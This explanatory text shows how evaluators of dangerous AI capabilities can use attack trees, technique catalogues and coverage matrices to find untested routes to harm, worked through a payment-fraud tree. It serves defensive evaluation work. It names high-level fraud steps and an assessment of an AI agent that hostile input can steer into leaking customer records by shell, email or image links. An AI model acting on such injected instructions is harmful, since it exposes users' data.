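# Attack trees and technique coverage matrices for finding untested routes to harm

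## Substitute routes and the tools for listing them

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it. A technique catalogue lists methods that attackers have used before. A coverage matrix is a table that lists steps or techniques alongside a set of tests, with grades for how well the tests cover each one. Security engineers use all three to find weaknesses that nobody has checked. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities can use them too, because testing one route to a goal provides little information about the others.

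Suppose a fraudster wants a firm to pay money into an account he controls. To find out whether an AI model would help him, testers write a detailed scenario in which he poses as one of the firm's suppliers, and they measure how well the model drafts his messages. The model does badly. The testers have learned something about supplier impersonation, but almost nothing about whether the model could help him take over an employee's account or recruit someone in the accounts department, and more tests of the same scenario would not change that. Account takeover and recruitment are substitute routes, which are other ways to the same goal that an attacker could take if one route were blocked, too costly or unavailable.

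### How a test comes to fit one pathway

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would help somebody cause serious harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such testing as the dominant way of measuring risk from these systems, and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as harms that major developers commonly consider. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running these tests on language models, defines a dangerous capability as the ability to advance an adversary "along a misuse path". It distinguishes this from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. The definition leaves open the important choice of which path to test.

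Listing routes to harm matters partly because developers have tied decisions to evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments, under which a developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report summarizes OpenAI's framework as rating a model "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. That distinction seems hard to apply without some list of existing pathways.

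Testers usually start from a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of turning a threat model into a test. A decision maker is considering whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about insiders, so the threat model covers only developers who work for the infrastructure operators. Insiders already know the target, so the ability to research it from outside is no longer a critical capability. The remaining one is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network. The paper's suggested pass mark is that the system writes code that moves laterally and causes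 damage 10% of the time.

These cuts are all sensible, because nobody can test everything. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to pick measurable capabilities that make a critical difference to an attacker. They also mention in passing that most threat models need several capabilities or have "multiple paths that might lead to harm". So it is a mistake to read the result as an answer to the question at the top. A system that fails the lateral movement test might still help an outsider, or an employee who doesn't need to move laterally because his ordinary account already reaches the target machine.

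Even in a longer and more realistic test, failure on one route is far from enough to rule out a danger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network in which the model has to extract sensitive data from a protected database. The attack chain has 32 steps in 9 milestones, and the score measures progress along it. Finishing the chain is enough to establish a danger, but a model that stalls has shown only that it could not get past a certain point of this attack on this network, under the conditions of the test.

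*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A list of routes can show which ones nobody has tested, but it cannot show whether a model failed a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

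### Schneier's safe

The standard introduction to attack trees, Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), uses the example of opening a safe. It puts this goal at the top of the diagram and four ways to achieve it underneath: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it opens easily later. Any one of the four is enough, so the goal is an OR node.

The branch for learning the combination divides again, because the thief can find the combination written down or get it from the owner. He can get it from the owner by bribery or by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief has to both listen to the conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

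The steps are the items at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down further. A route is a set of steps that achieves the goal and includes no unnecessary steps. Cutting the safe open is a route of one step, and eavesdropping is a route of two.

Schneier then marks each step as possible or impossible. Two rules carry the marks up the tree:

- An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and impossible if all of them are impossible.
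- An AND node is possible only if all of its children are possible.

With Schneier's illustrative values, the main branches come out like this:

- Open the safe (OR): **possible**
  - Pick the lock: impossible
  - Install the safe improperly: impossible
  - Cut the safe open: **possible**
  - Learn the combination (OR): **possible**
    - Find it written down: impossible
    - Get it from the owner (OR): **possible**
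      - Bribe the owner: **possible**
      - Eavesdrop (AND): impossible
        - Listen to the conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. Eavesdropping requires two steps, so it fails if either is impossible. Bribery is possible, which makes it possible to get the combination from the owner, and therefore to learn the combination and open the safe. Cutting opens the safe directly. That leaves bribery and cutting, and the owner has to deal with both to make the safe secure.

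Suppose the owner had instead hired a locksmith, watched him fail to pick the lock, and gone home reassured. The test would have been sound, but only as a test of the lock. Schneier finds the same mistake in arguments about PGP, an email encryption program. People worried about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, while his tree for the program showed much easier ways to read the messages that bypassed the cryptography.

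Under an AND node, one impossible step closes the whole branch. This makes it attractive to argue from inability, claiming that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot perform steps the harm requires. But the harm remains possible as long as any branch under an OR node is open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an external review of one such argument, accordingly treats credible pathways to harm that do not need the tested capabilities as a weakness in the case.

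Meta's safety framework is a good example of AND reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages in which Meta first tests whether a model has all the enabling capabilities for a given threat scenario, and tests further only if it does. This is a fair way to test a scenario, because the scenario as written fails if any one capability is missing. But the catastrophe could still happen if another scenario leads to it or if the missing capability has a substitute. The reviewers suggested that Meta use event trees or fault trees to set out the steps of each pathway more precisely.

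### Where attack trees came from

Attack trees descend from fault trees. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* traces the technique to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962 and its first successful use to the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, who developed it with A. Mearns for the US Air Force to evaluate the missile's launch control system. The analyst starts from an event that must not happen and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates.

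*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) recounts that Weiss applied the idea to security in 1991 with threat logic trees. His example was an attacker gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Amoroso made a similar proposal in 1994. The name "attack tree" came from *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). Schneier co-wrote that paper, but people often credit only his 1999 article. The 1998 paper also matched each vulnerability to the resources, access and risk tolerance of possible adversaries, so that defenders could ignore attacks that no real adversary would make.

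*Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) reports that industry has applied attack trees to voting schemes, the electricity sector and cash machine fraud. Meanwhile, researchers created many new notations. Kordy and colleagues counted more than 30 approaches, and *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) sorted 70 types of attack graph. For listing routes, however, plain AND and OR are enough.

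Substitution is a more pressing worry in security than in missile design. When engineers remove one cause of a valve failure, the other causes do not usually become more likely, but an attacker who finds one route closed can turn to another. A branch may therefore look unlikely today only because an easier one is still open.

### Catalogues and matrices

A tree contains only what its makers thought of. Fault trees already had this limit, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that they cover only the faults the analyst judges realistic. Schneier says his own tree for the safe is incomplete and asks readers what else they can think of. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2014) suggests pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and then hitting it with a hammer. An analyst could ask "how else might someone open this?" for a long time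 without thinking of that. Among other checks, Shostack recommends comparing the tree with a library of known attacks.

A technique catalogue is such a library. The best known in computer security is ATT&CK, from the American not-for-profit organisation MITRE, which groups techniques (general methods of attack) under tactics (the attacker's immediate aims). ATT&CK documents how adversaries compromise an organisation's computer systems, while MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, covers techniques specific to AI, such as those directed at a model or its data (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, 2026). AI evaluators already use ATT&CK to choose what to test. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), for instance, used its tactics as a guide when selecting tasks for language models, to cover several phases of an attack. A catalogue of computer intrusions will not be enough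 for the fraudulent payment, but Shostack reprints a tree from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that draws on actual fraud investigations.

The coverage matrix records what somebody has done about each entry. Defenders use it to find attacks they might not notice. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counted the data sources listed for detecting each of 333 ATT&CK techniques. It called coverage thin when a technique had two sources or fewer, and zero when it had none. Widely used techniques with thin coverage went into the most urgent tier. Evaluators can use the matrix to record tests instead of detection. *CritBench* (2026), which tests language models on the control systems of electrical substations, maps its 81 tasks onto the version of ATT&CK for industrial systems. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) compared six public benchmarks of attacks on language models with a matrix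 of 24 cells and found that at least 18 cells had no standardised test.

Each tool supplies something the others lack. The tree lists alternative routes to one particular goal, such as recruiting a clerk instead of impersonating a supplier. The catalogue lists methods seen elsewhere that the tree's makers may have forgotten, but it does not show which of them add up to a fraudulent payment. The matrix shows what testers have tried. It would show at a glance that all fifty-one tests are on the supplier branch, but only if someone had already entered the other branches as rows.

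This suggests an order of work. Evaluators first build a tree for the harm in their threat model and extract every route from it, since an attacker has to complete a whole route to do any damage. Next they search one or more catalogues for methods that the tree lacks, add them, and extract the routes again. They map the existing tests only after this, because an earlier map would leave out the branches that nobody had thought of. They will probably find more untested routes than they can test, so they have to set priorities, partly by uplift, which is how much the AI system improves on what an attacker could do without it. Last, they judge whether the list of routes is complete enough for the claim they want to make. If a colleague who has never seen the tree can quickly name a plausible missing route, they go back and add it.

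## How to build an attack tree for an AI misuse goal

Shostack warns that attack trees are very hard to create "despite their surface appeal". Much of the difficulty comes from a few early choices that seem to be only about wording.

### Word the goal as an outcome

Suppose the evaluators in the fraud example write "deceive an employee into making a payment" at the top of the tree, because their worry began with a model that drafts persuasive messages. If they then ask how else someone might deceive an employee, they will think of phone calls as well as emails. But they will miss the employee who knowingly takes part, and the fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details so that the firm pays him in its ordinary monthly run. Neither route fits the goal as worded, so the evaluators will not find either one by working carefully further down the tree.

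An outcome is something that is true once the attack has succeeded, however the attacker achieved it. Here it could be "the fraudster has a payment the firm did not owe him, and can keep it". Schneier also words the goal of his PGP tree as an outcome, reading an encrypted message. The goal "break the encryption" would have excluded the hidden camera and the program that records keystrokes.

A goal worded as a method produces a small tree that the team can finish quickly, and most of its steps resemble tests the team already knows how to run. The tree can also serve as one branch of a larger tree, but it is a mistake to treat it as covering the whole harm.

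An outcome can also be too wide. "The firm loses money" would include warehouse fires and bad investments. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing risks to AI agents, limits the goal by having it name an asset, the security property at stake (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and the concrete harm. Its example is customers' personal data taken from a production database. *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees* (Paul, 2014), which draws on risk assessments for the Galileo satellite system, gives a practical reason for choosing a goal that matters to the organisation's operations. Someone responsible for that goal is then easy to find and can discuss whether the tree is relevant and complete. For example, a finance director could say a lot about how money might leave the firm, but little about a tree headed "generate persuasive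 text".

Shostack also allows the root to be a component of the system, with the things that can go wrong with it underneath. A tree with "voice imitation" as its root would leave out every fraud that needs no voice. AI developers may still be drawn to this kind of root because they already have a component to start from.

The words "and can keep it" also add a step to the tree. A bank may be able to recall a payment, so the fraudster has to move the money elsewhere before that happens. If the evaluators cared only about money leaving the firm, this step would not belong on the tree.

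### Fix what the attacker starts with

Different attackers need different steps to reach the same goal. A clerk in the accounts department, for example, already has a login and does not need to steal one. UK Government Security's *Performing threat modelling* therefore places the study of attackers' motivation, intent and capability before threat modelling. GDS's *Threat Modelling*, guidance for teams that build British government services, says that a payment service is likely to attract organised criminals after money, while state-backed attackers are a more likely threat to the main government website.

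Paul does the opposite and adds the attackers last, after laying out the parts of the system and the threats to each part. One tree can then be used for several attackers. Analysts are also less likely to remove a branch permanently because of an early guess about what the attacker they have in mind would bother to do.

For AI misuse, it seems best to define the attacker's starting position first but keep steps he cannot perform on the tree. In ordinary security work, analysts worry less about steps beyond an attacker's skill. Van hamme and colleagues, for example, give the lowest "capability fit" to a low-skilled attacker facing a task that demands a lot of skill. But an AI model might supply the skill he lacks, and evaluators who had removed the step would never test for that. Shostack recommends marking such nodes instead of deleting them, so later readers can see that somebody considered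 them.

The fraudster in the running example works alone, with a computer, a modest sum of money and no contacts inside the firm. He can write passable business English. He cannot imitate a voice or write code that exploits a software flaw, but both steps stay on the tree.

### Ask "how else?" before "what next?"

An analyst extends an attack tree by asking two questions: "How else could this happen?" to find alternatives, and "What next?" to find the other steps that an alternative requires. Most people would start with the second question because it is easy to imagine an attack as a story, such as a fraudster studying a firm, writing to a clerk, receiving the payment and moving the money. Once the story feels complete, the next idea is likely to be a variation on it.

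Schneier's instructions avoid this by having the analyst try to think of every attack on the goal and add them all to the tree before repeating the exercise one level down. Following a single story to its end is still worth doing afterwards, because it turns up practical requirements, such as moving the money, that a list of headings would leave out.

Shostack suggests people, process and technology as one set of prompts for the first level. In the fraud example, "people" suggests deceiving an employee, and asking "how else?" a second time suggests recruiting one. "Process" suggests changing the stored bank details that the firm uses to pay suppliers. "Technology" suggests ways to get at those details. The evaluators then ask "how else?" again within each branch. An employee might believe a written message or a phone call in a manager's voice. Someone could get into the firm's systems through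 unpatched software or with a login obtained by deception.

Only now do they ask "what next?", and the answers complete the tree:

- The fraudster has a payment the firm did not owe him, and can keep it (AND)
  - The firm has paid him (OR)
    - A deceived employee has paid (AND)
      - **S1** Gather details on staff and suppliers
      - The employee believes the request (OR)
        - **S2** Write a convincing message
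        - **S3** Imitate a manager's voice
    - A genuine payment has gone to his account (AND)
      - He has access to the firm's systems (OR)
        - **S4** Obtain a login by deception
        - **S5** Exploit unpatched software
      - **S6** Change a supplier's bank details unnoticed
    - **S7** Recruit an insider
  - **S8** Move the money out

As a formula, the tree is:

S8 AND ( [S1 AND (S2 OR S3)] OR [(S4 OR S5) AND S6] OR S7 )

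### Separate OR from AND

In the outline above, the word in brackets applies to the items directly beneath it. Published trees are often unclear about this. In an outline Shostack modelled on real trees for attacks on elections, "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" sit under "attack voting equipment", and a reader can't tell whether the attacker needs both or only one. Adding "(and)" at the end of a line hardly helps, because it might refer to the line's children or to its neighbours.

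He advises people to use OR trees, which are simpler. An AI evaluator usually needs AND nodes as well, to show which abilities must be combined. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes an attacker who can steal from a bank account either through a cash machine or by hacking the online system. The cash machine branch requires both the victim's card and the PIN, so help with only one is not enough.

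Confusing AND with OR distorts the result in either direction. If the evaluators joined S2 and S3 with AND, the whole deception branch would seem closed when the model could not imitate voices, even though a written message would still work. If they joined S4 and S6 with OR, a stolen login alone would seem enough to make the firm pay him.

A simple check is to cross out one child and ask whether the parent could still happen. S1 is a borderline case. It is treated as necessary on the assumption that nobody at this firm would pay on a request that gets the names of its staff and suppliers wrong. If a generic fake invoice sent to thousands of firms might also get paid, S1 is helpful but not necessary, and the generic invoice needs its own branch. This matters most for inability arguments, because each unnecessary step under an AND node adds a place where the attack appears to fail.

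The placement of S8 is a matter of choice. Paul recommends putting AND nodes as low in the tree as possible, because they make branches depend on each other and a high AND node is harder to read. Writing A, B and C for the three ways of getting the firm to pay, the rule of logic that permits the move is:

S8 AND (A OR B OR C) = (S8 AND A) OR (S8 AND B) OR (S8 AND C)

Both sides describe the same attacks. The right-hand side makes each branch complete, but S8 appears three times, so a count of the leaves gives ten instead of eight. The single S8 is tidier as long as moving the money is the same task in every branch. If it isn't, the evaluators should write separate steps.

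A plain AND node doesn't record order either. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) uses a "sequential AND" node for steps that must happen in a set order. Testers need to know the order if they want to run a whole attack from start to finish, but it doesn't affect the list of steps in each attack.

### Stop at a step somebody could test

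Each step should be small enough that a test can clearly show whether the model can do it. "Deceive an employee" is too large because it covers both email and speech, and a model may write excellent emails but produce no speech at all. A single result for both would be hard to interpret, and the team would probably test only the emails and record the whole step as tested.

Evaluators can also split steps too finely. If they split S2 into emails, text messages, letters and chat, the tree would have four steps instead of one but no new way to commit fraud, and four nearly identical tests would look like four times the coverage. A reasonable rule is to split a step only when the result for one variant would be a poor predictor of the result for another.

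Van hamme and colleagues go further down the tree, to what they call attack vectors. A vector is one technique as it occurs in one particular system, such as hidden instructions that reach an AI agent in a customer's support email. This detail suits their purpose, because they want to know which safeguards work, and safeguards that stop one vector can miss a similar one. A tree about what a model can do for a criminal seldom needs that much detail, and for a weapon the detail would itself be dangerous.

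S7 is nearly as broad as a single step should be. Testers could measure how well a model helps someone plan an approach to an employee, but if they find that choosing the right person and persuading him are quite different problems, they should divide the step.

### Give the tree to people who did not draw it

The last step in Schneier's procedure is to give the tree to someone else, who adds any nodes they think of, and to repeat this as necessary, possibly over several months. UK Government Security also recommends feedback from people who were not in the original workshops. GDS suggests inviting user researchers and product managers, who often bring more varied perspectives than security staff alone. For the payment fraud tree, someone who has worked in an accounts department would be an obvious choice.

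A sensible way to divide the work is to collect ideas from many people, have one person arrange them into a tree, and then show the result to new readers. Shostack describes a team that built a large set of trees for attacks on American elections. They collected threats from the literature, brainstorming and their own research, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. This failed, and individuals had to do the sorting. Shostack concludes that organising a tree may need one person or a very close-knit team.

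Another option, which takes more work, is to have two people draw the tree separately and then compare, so that the first tree doesn't influence the second person's thinking. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, suspect that two people who did this for the same scenario would produce "completely different" trees. They did not test this hypothesis, though Paul found on large projects that experts build trees in different ways. Some differences would be routes that one person missed, but others would only reflect different ideas of what a node is.

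### Decide what a node stands for

That confusion is the main subject of Oliveira and colleagues' paper. They compare attack trees with a formal account of risk and find that people who build the trees use the same kind of node for goals, events, situations and even physical objects. In one published tree, about an attack on an industrial control system (SCADA), the nodes include "Unavailable Network", which is a situation, and "Database", which is an object. One complete attack in that tree runs from "Database" through "Incorrect estimates to customers" to "SCADA Compromised", and it is unclear what the attacker is supposed to do to the database.

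Papers also define the nodes differently. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) treats leaves as the attacker's activities and the nodes above them as "transitional states or attacker sub-goals". *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* allows a leaf to be either an action or a point where someone may detect the attacker.

The AND node has the same problem. Oliveira and colleagues discuss a small tree for obtaining a PIN, in which a "cryptoattack" requires both "intercept transactions" and "use (weak) plain RSA" (RSA is an encryption method). They find six ways to read the connection. For example, the two items might be parts of the attack, causes of it, or statements that must both be true.

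An AI evaluator can test whether a model helps an attacker do something, such as intercept transactions. If a fact about the victim, such as whether they use weak encryption, had its own leaf, the matrix would show a gap that no test of a model could fill. Worse, somebody might mark the leaf "impossible" because this particular victim is well protected, and then report the closed branch as evidence that the model is safe.

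Mixing outcomes with actions causes double counting. If "the employee believes the request" were placed beside S2 under an AND node, the attack would seem to require two achievements, when the belief is only the result of a successful message. The mixing also makes the numbers that analysts attach to nodes harder to interpret, and Oliveira and colleagues reasonably ask what it would mean to give a goal a cost or a level of skill.

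Their own remedy is to build a general model of risk, with attackers, victims, assets and vulnerabilities all explicit, and to generate attack trees from it. For a team with one misuse goal and a few weeks, this is probably more than the problem requires. A labelling rule removes most of the ambiguity, and the payment tree follows one:

- A leaf is an action by the attacker, and its label starts with a verb.
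- A node above the leaves is a state that holds once the steps beneath it have succeeded.
- A condition of the victim, such as having unpatched software, goes in a note beside the step that depends on it.

*Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) offers a stricter version, which labels every node with a starting state and an end state. In S4, the fraudster starts with no access and ends with a working login. S6 starts with a login that has permission to edit supplier records. The end of S4 doesn't match the start of S6, because most employees' logins would not have that permission. The evaluators must either narrow S4 to employees who have it or add a step for gaining it. Writing down the states revealed this mismatch, although Oliveira and colleagues rightly object that formal labels depend on a separate model of the system, which may itself be ambiguous or wrong.

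### From impact scenarios to trees

MATRA is a recent example of much of this procedure. Van hamme and colleagues applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, in an imagined deployment where a lone developer uses the agent to help run an online booking business. The agent here is the target of the attack rather than the criminal's assistant, but an attack tree for a misuse goal can be built the same way.

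The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and lists its assets, of which there were seven. Next comes the choice of threat sources. The authors kept four: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents. They then rated the damage if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and derived nine impact scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. Each scenario became the root of a tree, which they built in three stages:

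1. They broke the impact down into objectives that must all succeed.
2. They chose techniques for each objective, with the help of public catalogues of attacks on AI systems.
3. They matched each technique to the concrete vectors present in this deployment.

Every scenario needed two objectives. To steal customer records, an attacker has to manipulate the agent's behaviour and also get the data out. The likelihood of each objective is that of its easiest vector, and the likelihood of the whole scenario is that of its harder objective:

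likelihood of scenario = minimum over objectives (maximum over vectors)

The theft of customer records, which scored 9, the top of the scale, shows why the alternatives matter. Putting the agent's command tool in a sandbox with no network access stopped the agent from sending data out by shell command. The score stayed at 9 because the agent could still send an email or hide the data in the web address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The score fell to 3 only with further controls on outgoing email and on links in the agent's replies.

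The trees omit attacks that bypass the agent. Their roots are outcomes, but the first level down requires the attacker to manipulate the agent. Someone who broke in through the booking website, which uses the same database, would have the same records without touching the agent. This restriction is fair for an assessment of the agent, but it would be a serious gap in a tree of all the ways to steal the records. The paper states that completeness depends on the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.

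### Trees that language models draw

If asking "how else?" is tedious, a language model might do it instead. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), written by five people at Amazon Web Services, describes a system that does this for cloud software. One AI agent reads a program's source code and describes the application, and another writes a list of threats. Further agents then draw one tree per threat, in parallel. A separate program matches each step to a technique in ATT&CK by comparing the wording of their descriptions. Simple automatic checks reject malformed output, and people can correct the results at three points, one of which includes a question about missing threats.

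They ran it on seven sample applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application, at an average cost of $7.78. Three language models scored the results on 16 dimensions, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. The trees averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. The panel accepted only 29% of the matches to ATT&CK techniques.

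The authors also asked the same model to do everything in a single call. The comparison is mixed:

| | Full system | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Acceptable technique matches | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Distinct techniques per application | 89 | about 29 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

Leo and colleagues conclude that the full system wins decisively on coverage. It does produce more steps, but a single long chain can have many steps without adding alternatives. A panel of language models rated the trees on several dimensions, including "completeness", which meant how well each tree covered attack vectors and phases. Nobody counted how many attacks from a known list the system had found. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may share blind spots with the generator. A second judge from a different model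 family gave similar scores, but it also rated only what was already in the trees.

Their worked example contains two of the errors discussed above. The threat is that a malicious insider, or someone who has compromised one of the application's cloud roles, could read private chat records. The root of the tree is to extract the records "via insider IAM access" (IAM is the system of cloud permissions). This words the goal as a method and leaves no natural place for the compromised role. Another of the system's trees might cover it, but the agents drawing the trees cannot consult each other. The tree also starts from a leaf stating that the insider holds the necessary permissions. The program matched this leaf to an ATT&CK technique for running code, and the panel rejected the match because the leaf describes a condition, not an action.

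Other work has the same gap. *SynAT* (2026) builds trees automatically from online discussions and scores them by their similarity to reference trees. A tree loses marks for missing a branch that is in the reference, but gets no credit for including one that the discussion never mentioned. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs by language models with those of human experts, including for completeness, but on set exercises. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* does count omissions, but for the easier task of extracting attacks that researchers had already described in papers. Its language model pipeline caught 76 of the 85 attacks that an expert found in 13 papers. It tended to miss the less established attacks, which a human team is also most likely to forget.

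There is little evidence yet on whether language models can find the branches that people miss. Researchers could test this by removing branches from an expert's tree and checking whether a model restores them. Until someone does, evaluators can reasonably use a model to suggest additional branches, provided that a person checks each suggestion and nobody assumes the tree is complete because the model suggests nothing new.

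## How to extract every route and find the steps that block them all

Once the evaluators have drawn the payment tree, they can list its routes by hand in a few minutes without making any further judgements about fraud. A small change to the same procedure gives the blocking sets. A blocking set includes at least one step from every route, so stopping all of its steps stops the fraud. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it is incapable needs to show that it fails at every step in a blocking set, and failure on a single route is usually far from enough.

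### What a tree means

Two teams can draw the same attacks as different trees, so it helps to have a test for whether two trees actually describe different attacks. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) proposes that a tree means the list of attacks it describes, where an attack is a collection of steps. Its example is a tree for getting a free lunch, which reduces to six attacks. Two of them are to order a meal and then either climb out of the bathroom window or run.

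On this view, the nodes between the goal and the steps only reflect how the analyst worked. Moving S8 from the top of the payment tree into each branch redraws the tree without changing its meaning. Mauw and Oostdijk also proved that two rules, merging an AND node into an AND node above it and distributing AND over OR, are enough to turn any tree into any other with the same meaning.

Their list can include attacks with unnecessary steps. For the tree "a OR (a AND b)" it has two entries, {a} and {a, b}, although nobody who has done a needs b. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, keep only the minimal attacks, which are the routes. Three rules define the routes of any tree:

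- The only route to a single step is the step itself.
- The routes to "X OR Y" are the routes to X together with the routes to Y.
- The routes to "X AND Y" are all the ways of joining one route to X with one route to Y.

If steps appear in more than one place, the last two rules can produce sets that contain other sets, and the analyst deletes these.

The minimal attacks are enough to identify every successful attack, because adding a step in an AND/OR tree never turns success into failure. The payment tree has 8 steps, which form 256 possible sets. Of these, 103 achieve the goal, and each contains at least one of five minimal routes. In real attacks, an extra step can sometimes cause failure. For example, a phone call on top of a convincing email might make the clerk suspicious. But the fraudster can leave out the call, so the route without it still exists.

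### Expand the tree from the top

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes MOCUS, a standard method engineers developed for fault trees. The analyst starts with a table whose only entry is the goal and keeps replacing each node with its children. The children of an AND node all go in the same row. For an OR node, the analyst makes one copy of the row for each child. When only steps remain, the analyst deletes any row that contains every step of another row.

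For the payment tree, "paid" stands for the firm having paid him, "deceived" for the branch with the deceived employee, and "diverted" for the branch where a genuine payment goes to his account:

| Action | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | goal |
| Expand the goal (AND) | paid, S8 |
| Expand "paid" (OR) | deceived, S8 |
| | diverted, S8 |
| | S7, S8 |
| Expand "deceived" and "diverted" (AND) | S1, employee believes the request, S8 |
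| | access to systems, S6, S8 |
| | S7, S8 |
| Expand the two remaining nodes (OR) | S1, S2, S8 |
| | S1, S3, S8 |
| | S4, S6, S8 |
| | S5, S6, S8 |
| | S7, S8 |

No row contains another, so all five are routes:

- **R1** {S1, S2, S8}: deceive an employee with a written message
- **R2** {S1, S3, S8}: deceive an employee with an imitated voice
- **R3** {S4, S6, S8}: obtain a login by deception and divert a payment
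- **R4** {S5, S6, S8}: exploit unpatched software and divert a payment
- **R5** {S7, S8}: recruit an insider

Suppose a reviewer points out that a recruited insider could also provide access to the firm's systems, and the evaluators add S7 beside S4 and S5. The expansion then produces a sixth row, {S6, S7, S8}. It contains R5, so they delete it. An insider who can already make the payment doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details.

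The deletion is only correct if S7 means the same thing in both places. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) describes a computer with two processors, each with its own branch of the tree. Both branches include the same power supply, so its failure is a single event. In the fraud, however, the first insider might be a manager who approves payments and the second a receptionist who only has a login. Recruiting the receptionist is then a different step, so it needs its own label, and the sixth row stays. Checking each row before deleting it helps avoid losing a real route through careless labelling.

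### When there are too many routes to list

If no step appears twice in the tree, the evaluators can check the expansion by counting the routes without listing them. They add the branches' route counts under each OR and multiply them under each AND. The deception branch has 1 × 2 = 2 routes, the diversion branch has 2 × 1 = 2, and the insider adds 1, for a total of 5.

This multiplication can also make the number of routes grow exponentially. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, has a chain of 32 steps. If an attacker had two ways to do each step, the tree would have only 64 leaves but 2³² routes, which is more than four billion.

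Analysts can often avoid the list by calculating from the bottom of the tree up, as Schneier does with his "possible" and "impossible" marks. This takes time roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. Steps that appear in more than one branch cause trouble, however. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give this example:

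(a OR b) AND (b OR c)

Suppose a costs the attacker 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The bottom-up calculation takes b as the cheaper option on each side and adds the two, for a total of 4. The correct total is 2, because performing b once satisfies both sides, but the calculation handles each side separately and so counts b twice. In a fraud, b might be an insider who both lends his login and approves the change of bank details.

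*Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) describes this as assuming that the attacker must perform a shared step once for each parent. That assumption is sometimes correct. An attacker who needs background research on two different employees must do it twice, so the evaluators should draw two steps.

Yes-or-no marks are safe even with shared steps, because counting "possible" twice still gives "possible". Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove this for a family of calculations that also includes the minimum skill an attacker needs. So an evaluator who only wants to know whether the goal is reachable can keep using Schneier's rules on any tree. The known results on difficulty are:

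| Task | No shared steps | Shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the goal possible or impossible | Time proportional to the tree's size | The same |
| Find the smallest route | Time proportional to the tree's size | NP-hard |
| List every route | Can take exponential time | Can take exponential time |

"NP-hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Budde and Stoelinga proved the problem NP-hard by showing that a fast method would also solve a famously hard problem in logic, deciding whether a formula can be true. The hard part is finding the smallest route. An analyst can easily find a route that may not be the smallest by starting with all the steps, crossing them out one at a time, and putting a step back only if the goal fails without it. This takes eight checks for the payment tree.

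Binary decision diagrams help with the harder tasks. A diagram of this kind asks about one step at a time and merges any questions that lead to the same outcomes. For the payment tree it could look like this:

| Has he done it? | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| S8 | Ask about S7 | Fraud fails |
| S7 | Fraud succeeds | Ask about S1 |
| S1 | Ask about S2 | Ask about S6 |
| S2 | Fraud succeeds | Ask about S3 |
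| S3 | Fraud succeeds | Ask about S6 |
| S6 | Ask about S4 | Fraud fails |
| S4 | Fraud succeeds | Ask about S5 |
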